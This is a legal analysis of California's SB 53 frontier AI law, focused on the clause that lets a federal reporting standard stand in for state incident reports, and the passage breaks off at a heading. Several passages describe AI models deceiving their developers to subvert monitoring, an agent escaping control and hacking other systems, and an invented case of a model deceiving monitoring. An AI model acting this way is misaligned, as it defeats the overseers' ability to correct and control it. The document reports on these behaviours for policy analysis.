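# The Federal-Equivalence Clause in California's SB 53 Incident Reporting Rules

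## What does SB 53 require AI developers to report?

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a state law on the safety of the most powerful, or "frontier", AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its duties took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). California was the first state to pass a statute specifically on frontier AI safety (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53 relies on disclosure and does not require companies to get a license or their models to pass any particular test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety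 practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. An analysis for a California Assembly committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

Four duties make up most of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025):

- Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. It describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to safety incidents, among other things. The company must review it at least once a year.
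- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic version covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents.
- No frontier developer may silence or retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they warn the authorities, with reasonable cause, of a serious danger from catastrophic risk or of a breach of the act.

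SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith.

### Which companies and which risks

A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

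A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Because the definition also covers computing power that the developer "intends to use", a company can come under the act before it finishes training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

It is hard to say how many companies SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI "and others" as companies under SB 53 and similar laws. One reason is that developers don't have to state in a transparency report how much computing power went into a model, so outsiders may have to estimate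 whether it passed the threshold. The law's definitions, including the thresholds, may also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

The definition of catastrophic risk sets a high bar. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

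- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature excluded risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excluded a fall in a company's share price from what counts as property damage.

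These limits exclude many risks that an ordinary person would call catastrophic. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a risk of hundreds of deaths from a model might fail the single-incident test if the deaths would occur through separate channels and at different times. The institute also noted that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a human directs the model to commit, however large.

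### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report depends on a narrower term. Critical safety incidents come in four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts; whoever holds them can, in effect, run the model.)
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
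3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception inside an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Developers must report tampering with model weights or loss of control of a model only if it kills or injures at least one person. A catastrophic risk that materializes can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, since property damage above $1 billion also qualifies. Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report even when it causes no harm, as the Institute for Law & AI observed.

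If a thief copied all the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it to California unless the theft led to an injury or to harm on the catastrophic scale. The developer also would not have to report an AI agent that escaped its operator's control and broke into other computers, provided that nobody was hurt, losses stayed below $1 billion and no qualifying deception was involved. When OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the event did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

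The deception category does not fully fill this gap, because it has its own conditions. It covers only deception aimed at the developer, not at a user or an outside company. It also excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it, but on a plain reading that exclusion would not apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of its programming skill. The hardest condition is probably the last, that the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes the initial judgment about this, and it holds most of the evidence and has an obvious interest in the answer.

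The whistleblower part of the act has its own definition of "critical safety incident." It applies to all foundation models and includes interference with model weights that leads only to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not widen what companies must report.

### Deadlines and contents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates California's disaster response, within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A page or two could satisfy these requirements. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) criticized the state laws for not specifying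 what investigation must follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep.

The Legislature did not define "discovering", which matters when the facts emerge slowly, as they might when engineers spend weeks working out whether a model misled them. New York's law is stricter on this point. It gives a developer 72 hours, and that period can start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

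If a developer learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES. The developer probably must also report to Cal OES within 15 days. This is not explicit in the law, but the 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident, and nothing in the emergency rule expressly cancels it.

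The emergency rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, which for most of the categories means that harm has already happened. If there has been no injury and no qualifying deception so far, a developer that foresees a death tomorrow may have no duty under this rule to warn anyone, though other laws might impose one.

A developer that learns more after its initial report may file an amended one but does not have to. Because the developer may know little after 15 days, the state could be left with an initial report that the developer no longer believes. Reports about foundation models below the frontier threshold are also voluntary, though the act encourages them.

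Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, using the same secure portal as developers. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page places the portal under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Large frontier developers also use it to submit summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. Because they cover risks rather than past events, the summaries may give the state some warning before anyone is hurt.

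### What happens to a report

Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report that a developer submits, and may review reports from the public. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may then send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. Neither is required to share reports, so a federal agency that wants to know about incidents in California depends on the state's discretion.

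The public will see very little of what developers report, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which ordinarily lets people request documents from state agencies. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

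From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The act provides this summary in place of the incident reports themselves. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, lists the first one as due on that date. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because the law covers so few companies, even a count of incidents by type might identify one of them, so the early reports may well contain little detail.

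The Institute for Law & AI found that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior after reviewing a report, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. For now, the reports mainly provide the state with information. That could change if California adopts the Government Operations Agency's November 2026 recommendations to expand incident reporting and create a power to order emergency shutdowns. Newsom's office announced the proposals in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

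### Penalties

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the act's reporting and transparency rules. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. A company can incur a penalty by failing to report an incident, failing to publish or transmit a required document, making a prohibited false statement or departing from its own safety framework. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

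These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents on the same deadlines, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. xAI was in this position if the Institute for Law & AI was right in January 2026 that it was a frontier developer but not a large one. An employee of a smaller developer could still report the failure to the authorities, with legal protection for doing so.

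The section of the act that requires developers to report incidents also contains the federal-equivalence clause, which gives them another way to meet that requirement. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least "substantially equivalent" to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated document satisfies the state requirement to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

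## How does the federal-equivalence clause work?

The clause consists of subdivisions (h), (i) and (j) of section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, the section that requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Subdivision (h) covers the designation of a federal standard. Subdivision (i) covers how a developer opts in to that standard and what happens if the developer fails to meet it. Subdivision (j) requires Cal OES to revoke a designation if its conditions are no longer met.

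### What Cal OES may designate

Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only by adopting a regulation, so a letter or website notice would not be enough. The federal document must meet two main conditions. First, it must contain standards or requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Second, it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

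Under the enacted text, Cal OES may designate only federal documents that meet "all of the following conditions". A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), written the week Newsom signed the bill, instead joins the conditions with "or". On that reading, Cal OES could designate a federal document on catastrophic risk that had no reporting rules, or a broad reporting rule intended only for ordinary computer crime. The California Legislature also wrote the conditions in the singular, so two federal documents that each meet only some of them probably could not qualify together.

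The Legislature wrote that Cal OES "may" adopt such regulations, so Cal OES can leave the clause unused even if Congress passes a reporting law stricter than California's in every respect. A developer that wants a designation can ask for one. Any interested person may petition a state agency to adopt, amend or repeal a regulation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Government Code § 11340.6* (2026), a legal research site's copy of the statute. Counsel Stack's *California Government Code § 11340.7* (2026) states that the agency has 30 days to respond and must explain a refusal. But a court is unlikely to order Cal OES to adopt a regulation that the Legislature made optional.

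### How a developer opts in and out

Once a designation is in force, a developer that wants to use it declares its intent to Cal OES. The Legislature set no form or deadline for the declaration and did not require Cal OES to approve it. It also did not list declarations among the records exempt from the California Public Records Act, so members of the public might be able to find out which companies have opted in, even though they cannot obtain the incident reports.

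After the declaration, the law treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting section "to the extent that" it meets the designated standard. That phrase is hard to interpret when the federal standard covers less than California's rules. Suppose Cal OES designated a federal document that matched California's rules except that it omitted thefts of model weights that lead to injury, and a developer then suffered such a theft. Read literally, the clause makes compliance depend only on how fully the developer has met the federal standard. Since that standard required no report of the theft, the developer has met it in full and owes California no report either.

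On the other reading, deemed compliance extends only as far as the federal standard does, and the state duty continues for everything else. This reading fits the act's purpose better, and the Legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, but the literal reading fits the grammar better. If the literal reading is right, the only protection against gaps in a federal standard is Cal OES's decision whether to designate that standard, which gives Cal OES a reason to be strict when deciding.

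A developer can revoke its declaration at any time by notifying Cal OES, and the ordinary state rules then apply again. Revoking probably does not excuse an earlier failure to meet the federal standard, because subdivision (i) makes any such failure after a declaration a violation of the chapter, and nothing in that subdivision cancels the violation when the developer revokes.

The clause does not prevent a developer from declaring its intent after it discovers an incident. If the federal deadline were longer than California's 15 days, a company could declare late to get more time to report. Cal OES may be able to prevent this by regulation. The California Office of Administrative Law's *OAL Review for Compliance with the Six Substantive Standards* (2023) explains that courts generally infer that an agency with a statutory power may also make the rules needed to exercise it efficiently. It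 also warns that a regulation that alters or restricts a statute is void, so Cal OES could not go far beyond procedure.

### Voluntary guidance and absent reports

The clause covers federal guidance documents as well as laws and regulations, and the document may either impose requirements or state standards. Guidance is usually voluntary. If a federal agency wrote that developers should report an incident within ten days, a company that ignored the advice would break no federal rule. The guidance could still qualify under the clause, because the word "states" covers documents that set out a standard without making it mandatory.

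Once a developer declares its intent to follow the federal guidance, failing to meet the guidance's standards violates California law, although it may still have no consequences under federal law. How well this works depends on how the guidance is written. For example, a standard of reporting "promptly, where appropriate" would be very hard to violate.

The Legislature also specified that the federal document need not require any report to California. A developer can comply by reporting only to a federal agency, and SB 53 does not require the developer or the agency to send Cal OES a copy. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers submit to it, but this duty does not cover reports sent only to a federal agency. The annual report to the Legislature covers incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it could show a fall in incidents when developers had simply started reporting them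 to a federal agency instead.

Cal OES has discretion over whether to designate a document, so it could probably decline to designate one that left California uninformed. Requiring developers to send the state a copy as a condition of deemed compliance would be riskier. A developer would object that the Legislature deliberately left that condition out. Cal OES could reply that a regulation may add a requirement if it serves the statute's purpose and doesn't contradict the statute, a principle that the California Office of Administrative Law's guide also recognizes.

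### Which state duties survive

Deemed compliance applies only to "this section", meaning section 22757.13. All the duties in section 22757.12 still apply, including those on safety frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. So do SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code.

Two sections cover the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to set up a confidential channel for the summaries, but the duty to send them comes from section 22757.12. A large developer that has opted for a federal standard must therefore still file them. California would then receive the developer's assessments of risk from internal use, while its incident reports would go elsewhere.

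Deemed compliance covers the 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because that rule is part of section 22757.13. If a designated document had no comparable emergency rule, a developer could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to warn anyone within a day. Other laws might still require a warning. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them, so opting in under California's clause would not excuse a developer from New York's 72-hour deadline.

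A large developer could also violate its own framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company promises in its framework to report to Cal OES, then switches to federal reporting without amending the framework, it commits a separate violation with its own penalty. If the amendment is material, the company must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

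### Can the state penalize a breach of the federal standard?

Failing to meet the designated standard is "a violation of this chapter", but SB 53's penalty section covers only certain breaches by large frontier developers. One is failing to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13". That wording exactly fits a missed report to Cal OES, but it fits a breach of a federal standard less well.

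The Attorney General's best argument depends on the phrase "to the extent that". A developer that never files the federal report has not met the federal standard, so it loses deemed compliance and the ordinary duty to report to Cal OES within 15 days applies. If it did not report to Cal OES either, it has failed to report as the section requires. The argument seems persuasive where the developer reported to nobody.

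This argument is less persuasive where the federal standard is stricter than California's. Suppose the designated document required a developer to preserve its logs and file a follow-up report after 60 days. A developer that reported the incident on time and then deleted the logs would have violated the chapter, but it might not have failed "to report an incident." It would point out that the Legislature could have penalized any violation of the chapter but chose to list particular ones. The Attorney General could answer that subdivision (i) is itself part of section 22757.13, so reporting as that section requires includes everything the designated document demands of a report. That reading might cover a missing follow-up report, but it probably would not cover the deleted logs.

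Morrison Foerster's summary also obscures this problem. It describes a failure to meet the federal standard as a violation of the reporting section, but the enacted text refers to "this chapter". The firm's wording makes the link to the penalty section appear somewhat stronger than it is.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports of any violation of the chapter, even one that carries no penalty. The act therefore protects safety staff who report a breach of the designated federal standard, including staff at smaller frontier developers that face no civil penalty.

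### The rulemaking behind a designation

California agencies must usually adopt regulations through a public procedure, which the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* describes. For a designation, it would run as follows:

1. Cal OES drafts the text of the regulation, a statement of its reasons and an estimate of the economic and fiscal effects.
2. It publishes a notice of the proposal in the California Regulatory Notice Register, which opens a public comment period of at least 45 days. Anyone who asks at least 15 days before the period closes can make Cal OES hold a hearing.
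3. If Cal OES makes substantial changes that people could have foreseen from the notice, it must allow at least 15 more days for comments on them. Less foreseeable changes require a new 45-day notice.
4. Cal OES responds to the comments and sends the file to the Office of Administrative Law within a year of the notice.
5. The Office of Administrative Law, which checks the work of other state agencies, has 30 working days to approve or reject the regulation.
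6. An approved regulation normally takes effect on the next of four quarterly dates, between one and four months after the office files it with the Secretary of State.

The Office of Administrative Law reviews regulations against six standards: authority, reference, consistency, clarity, nonduplication and necessity. A regulation designating a federal document should meet the authority standard, since SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES make such designations by regulation. It should also meet the nonduplication standard, because a state regulation may overlap with federal rules where a statute permits it and the agency identifies that statute. The consistency standard is harder to meet, because the designation conflicts with the statute that authorizes it if the federal document falls short of the conditions in subdivision (h).

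Clarity could be the biggest obstacle for voluntary guidance. The California Office of Administrative Law presumes that a regulation is unclear if a reader could reasonably interpret it in more than one way, or if it uses unfamiliar terms without defining them. When a regulation incorporates another document by reference, making it part of the regulation, the office applies its standards to that document as well. The office's *Submission of Documents to OAL* (2026) lists an exception for documents that the law specifically requires the agency to adopt, but SB 53 permits a designation and does not require one. Federal officials who write flexible advice for companies are not trying to meet this clarity standard, so their guidance might fail it.

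Cal OES might argue that it is not incorporating the federal document, because the regulation only names it and the statute determines the consequences. The argument has some force, but a developer that opts in can violate state law by departing from the document, which looks very much like making the document part of state law. A cautious agency would follow the incorporation rules. California courts accept incorporation. In *Kings Rehabilitation Center, Inc. v. Premo* (1999), the California Court of Appeal reasoned that the Legislature had agreed it could be useful in some cases.

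### Does a designation follow later federal changes?

The incorporation rules require a regulation to identify the outside document by title and date, unless a statute or other law requires the agency to adopt or enforce later amendments too. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a designation would most likely have to name a dated version of the federal document, and later versions would not replace it automatically.

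Constitutional law gives another reason for caution. *Why Incorporation May Be Unconstitutional* (2013), an article on California corporate law, quotes *Brock v. Superior Court* (1937), in which the state's Supreme Court explained that California may adopt another jurisdiction's existing rules, but that adopting its future rules is generally an unconstitutional delegation of legislative power. In *People v. Kruger* (1975), a court overturned a man's conviction for catching too many yellowfin tuna, partly because the state had adopted federal fishing regulations together with any future revisions. The article also notes that the Legislature continues to adopt future federal rules. For example, its definitions of several federal securities laws include amendments made after the state law took effect.

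A fixed reference can produce odd results, as it did in the Supreme Court of California's *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres, Inc.* (1948). California law let Japanese nationals lease property to the extent that "any treaty now existing" allowed. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, and later that year a company owned mainly by Japanese nationals signed a new lease on a theater in Stockton. The court upheld the lease because state law had incorporated the treaty as it stood when the Legislature referred to it, so the right to lease survived the treaty's end. The court chose this interpretation partly because it seriously doubted that California could let federal treaty-makers change state law in the future.

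The same approach would be awkward under SB 53 if a federal agency changed its guidance. If the agency tightened it, a developer could still satisfy California by following the old version. If the agency loosened it, developers would still have to report to California whatever the old version required, even if the agency no longer wanted those reports. Cal OES would need another full rulemaking to switch to the new version. The Office of Administrative Law has a shorter process for minor corrections, but an agency may use it only for changes that do not materially alter any requirement.

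It is also unclear how a fixed version fits with the duty to revoke. The old text would still be as strict as when Cal OES designated it, so Cal OES could argue that the conditions still held. But subdivision (h) uses the present tense in requiring a document that "imposes or states" reporting standards, and a document that the federal government has withdrawn arguably does neither. The duty to revoke would make little sense if no federal action could trigger it, so a court would probably find that at least a withdrawal does.

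### Revocation, and who could force it

Cal OES can choose whether to designate a federal standard (the statute says it "may"), but it must revoke a designation that no longer meets the conditions (the statute says it "shall").

Revocation requires action by Cal OES, however, and developers that have opted in keep their deemed compliance until then. Cal OES ordinarily cannot act quickly. The 45-day notice period applies to repealing a regulation as well as to adopting one, according to Counsel Stack's *California Government Code § 11346.4*, and so do the quarterly effective dates, according to Counsel Stack's *California Government Code § 11343.4* (2026). If the Office of Administrative Law filed the repeal on 1 June, it would normally take effect on 1 October. Some regulations take effect sooner. For example, a notice by the California Office of Administrative Law reported that two greenhouse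 gas regulations filed on 31 August 2026 would take effect the next day.

An emergency repeal would be much faster. The California Office of Administrative Law has ten calendar days to review one, according to its *What is the emergency rulemaking process?*, and the repeal can take effect as soon as the office approves it and files it with the Secretary of State. But Cal OES would have to show with specific facts that it needed to act immediately. Convenience, speculation and "general public need" do not count as emergencies, the news site California Globe reported, and an emergency regulation lasts at most 180 days unless the office allows it to be readopted. The collapse of a federal reporting channel might well qualify as an emergency, but a slightly longer federal deadline probably would not.

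If Cal OES did nothing, someone could ask a court for a writ of mandate, which orders an official to perform a legal duty. The closest precedent is the California Court of Appeal's *Newland v. Kizer* (1989). Residents of a nursing home sued because the state's health department had never issued regulations that a statute said it "shall" adopt. The department argued that it had discretion, but the court held that it must be ordered to adopt the regulations. The court relied on a definition in the state's Health and Safety Code under which "shall" is mandatory and "may" is permissive.

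The residents no longer needed the regulations by then, but the court let them sue as citizens with an interest in seeing the law carried out. Companies can sue on the same basis. In *Save the Plastic Bag Coalition v. City of Manhattan Beach* (2011), makers and distributors of plastic bags challenged the city's ban on the bags, arguing that the city should have studied the environmental effects first. They lost, but the Supreme Court of California held that they were entitled to sue and that corporations need not meet a higher standard than anyone else. A California resident, an AI safety group or a rival developer could therefore probably sue over SB 53.

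Such a suit could be harder to win than *Newland*, where nobody disputed that the regulations were missing. A court would first have to decide whether the federal standard still met the conditions. That would be easy if the federal agency had withdrawn its guidance and closed its reporting channel. If the agency had only extended a deadline by a week, the court would have to judge whether the standard was still substantially equivalent. California courts interpret statutes independently, but they give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially when the agency has been thorough and consistent, which would favor Cal OES in a close case.

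Someone who thinks a designation was unlawful from the start can challenge it in court. *Government Code section 11350* (Public.Law) allows any interested person to ask a court to declare whether a regulation is valid, without first petitioning the agency. The section also covers orders of repeal, so a developer that had come to rely on the federal route could challenge a revocation.

### A worked example

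Suppose a federal agency issues guidance asking developers to report critical safety incidents to it within ten days, and the guidance otherwise matches California's rules. The agency, the guidance, the events and Calder, a large frontier developer, are all invented, but the California deadlines are real.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The federal agency issues its guidance. |
| 5 March 2027 | Cal OES publishes a notice proposing to designate the version of 11 January. |
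| 19 April 2027 | The 45-day comment period ends. |
| 10–25 May 2027 | Cal OES takes comments on a revised text. |
| 14 June 2027 | Cal OES sends the file to the Office of Administrative Law. |
| 23 July 2027 | The office approves the regulation and files it with the Secretary of State. |
| 1 October 2027 | The designation takes effect. |
| 4 October 2027 | Calder declares its intent to follow the federal guidance. |
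| 8 November 2027 | Calder discovers that one of its models deceived the company's monitoring, in a way that makes this a critical safety incident. |
| 18 November 2027 | The federal deadline passes. |
| 22 November 2027 | Calder reports to the federal agency, four days late. |
| 23 November 2027 | California's 15-day deadline passes. Calder has sent Cal OES nothing. |

The designation took effect nearly seven months after notice, with no hearing or rejection in between. Calder's lateness has no federal penalty because the guidance is voluntary, but under California law it is a violation of the chapter.

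To obtain a civil penalty, the Attorney General would argue that Calder lost its deemed compliance when it missed the federal deadline, and so owed Cal OES a report by 23 November. Calder would answer that it met the federal standard in everything except timing, and that a government agency had its report within California's 15-day limit. The Attorney General seems to have the better argument, since Cal OES received no report and Calder had not qualified to report elsewhere instead. But the penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might well consider a four-day delay minor.

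Calder could have protected itself by sending the same report to Cal OES on 22 November, which would have met the state's ordinary deadline. Calder would still have violated the chapter, but the Attorney General would have had no obvious way to penalize the violation.

The Attorney General would also have to learn that the report was late. Calder's report is with a federal agency that has no duty under SB 53 to pass it on, so the Attorney General might have to hear about the delay from one of Calder's employees.

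## Where did the clause come from, and what was it meant to do?

The federal-equivalence clause was added to SB 53 late, most likely on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted. Legislative staff wrote very little about it. The idea was older. Newsom had linked state AI rules to federal action in 2024, and in August 2025 OpenAI asked California to let companies meet state requirements through federal or European frameworks.

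### The veto and the California Report

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a much tougher AI safety bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut the model down and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, reproduces much of the veto message. Newsom wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. He also pointed to the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was then developing. (The federal government has since renamed that body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

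Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. It recommended an "adverse event" reporting system, which collects reports of harm and malfunction once a product is in use. The experts favored a hybrid that would require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily. They argued that this would narrow the gap between what companies and governments know and help both respond to problems.

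As enacted, SB 53 follows the hybrid model but covers less than the experts had in mind, since it leaves out most near misses. They had included "near misses" among the things that reporting systems in other fields reveal, in a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of the bill.

The experts also suggested that states could use the technical infrastructure and expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardized risk evaluations. Of the passages quoted in the July analysis, this is the most similar to the federal-equivalence clause, but the similarity is slight. The suggestion concerns testing models rather than reporting incidents, and it would bring federal expertise into a state system without replacing any state duty.

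### When did the clause enter the bill?

SB 53 began in 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May. Senator Wiener then expanded it into a broader transparency bill, which he announced on 9 July in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He called the bill "a work in progress" and said he would refine it with stakeholders over the following weeks.

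In the July version of SB 53, developers would have reported critical safety incidents to the Attorney General. Federal standards had only a minor role, as the Attorney General would have had to consider thresholds in federal law, regulations or guidance, among other factors, when updating the definition of a large developer. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to several committee amendments, including a 24-hour emergency rule and outside audits from 2030. The committee's account of those amendments includes nothing about federal equivalence.

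The Assembly amended the bill again on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, according to the version history in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The clause most likely dates from 5 September, when the Assembly last amended the bill before it went to Newsom. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes that day's amendments as creating the act in its present form, with incident reports going to Cal OES. The clause gives its power to Cal OES, and the Assembly committee's analysis of the 5 September text lists it. The date is still an inference, because an earlier form of the clause could have appeared on 2 September, perhaps with the Attorney General in charge.

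Outsiders had little time to react. The Assembly sent the bill back to its privacy committee on 8 September, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The committee heard the bill on 11 September, and the full Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day. In its analysis, the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

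### What else changed by September?

The committee listed 13 ways in which amendments since July had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Among other things, the amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and barred local regulation of frontier models. The federal-equivalence clause is not on the list, but this is only weak evidence about its purpose, because the list was not meant to be complete and staff may not have thought the clause narrowed the bill.

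One item on the list does affect the clause. In July, developers would have had to report any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but by September they had to report it only if somebody died or was injured. This change also made it easier for federal standards to qualify under the clause. A federal rule that didn't cover thefts of weights that hurt nobody could match California's enacted definitions, but it would have missed a whole category of incident under the July ones.

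### What did legislative staff say it was for?

The Assembly committee's September analysis gave the clause one short paragraph at the end of its discussion of incident reporting. Staff concluded that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting" but did not explain how. Presumably they expected that a federal agency would have a model to copy and that companies would prefer to follow one national standard.

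The same paragraph describes the test for a federal document slightly differently from the statute. It refers to a standard that is "equivalent or stricter", omits the word "substantially", and uses "and" to join this to the condition about catastrophic risk. California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, so an opponent of a weak designation could cite the paragraph. But a court would be unlikely to let a staff summary override a word the Legislature put in the law.

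Other staff documents add little. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, repeats the list of 13 changes without adding the clause. Its cost estimate includes money for Cal OES to adopt regulations "if warranted", which fits the view that designation is optional. The document that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses prepared on 12 September does not mention the clause, so senators who relied on it when they considered the Assembly's amendments would not have known that the clause existed.

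### What did OpenAI ask for?

OpenAI first asked the federal government for relief from state rules. Chris Lehane of OpenAI argued in an interview, reported in Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*, that companies working with the federal AI Safety Institute should not also have to "go through the state stuff." In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The trade publication PYMNTS concluded that OpenAI now saw state governments, led by California's, as the faster route to uniform rules.

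In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it either signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code, and it had committed to work with CAISI on testing its models for capabilities relevant to national security.

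Lehane justified the request by arguing that duplicate rules would slow companies down without making anyone safer, and that federal bodies, unlike a state, could run tests that need classified or otherwise sensitive information. He also argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American competitors. OpenAI (2025) repeated the request in a public summary the next day.

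The letter did not mention SB 53 by name or discuss incident reporting. California enacted something much narrower:

| | OpenAI's request | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| State duties covered | State requirements for frontier developers in general | Incident reporting only |
| What can stand in for them | The EU Code or a parallel framework, or a safety agreement with a federal agency | A federal law, regulation or guidance document |
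| Minimum standard | None specified | Substantially equivalent to California's reporting rules, or stricter |
| State approval | No procedure specified | A Cal OES regulation |
| What the developer must do | Sign the framework or agreement | Declare its intent and then meet the federal standard |
| Breach of the outside standard | Not addressed | A violation of state law |
| Smaller companies | Exempt them from state rules that larger companies can more easily bear | Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but face no civil penalty |

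The biggest difference from OpenAI's proposal is that a developer must comply with a federal reporting standard to use SB 53's clause, and signing an agreement is not enough. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that had agreed to let CAISI test its models might have owed California no incident reports, even if the agreement did not require it to report incidents to anyone. Under SB 53, the federal document must itself contain reporting standards, and a private agreement between a company and CAISI would probably not count as a law, regulation or guidance document anyway.

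OpenAI also got nothing for having signed the EU Code, since even a European reporting rule stricter than California's could not qualify.

### What did other companies want?

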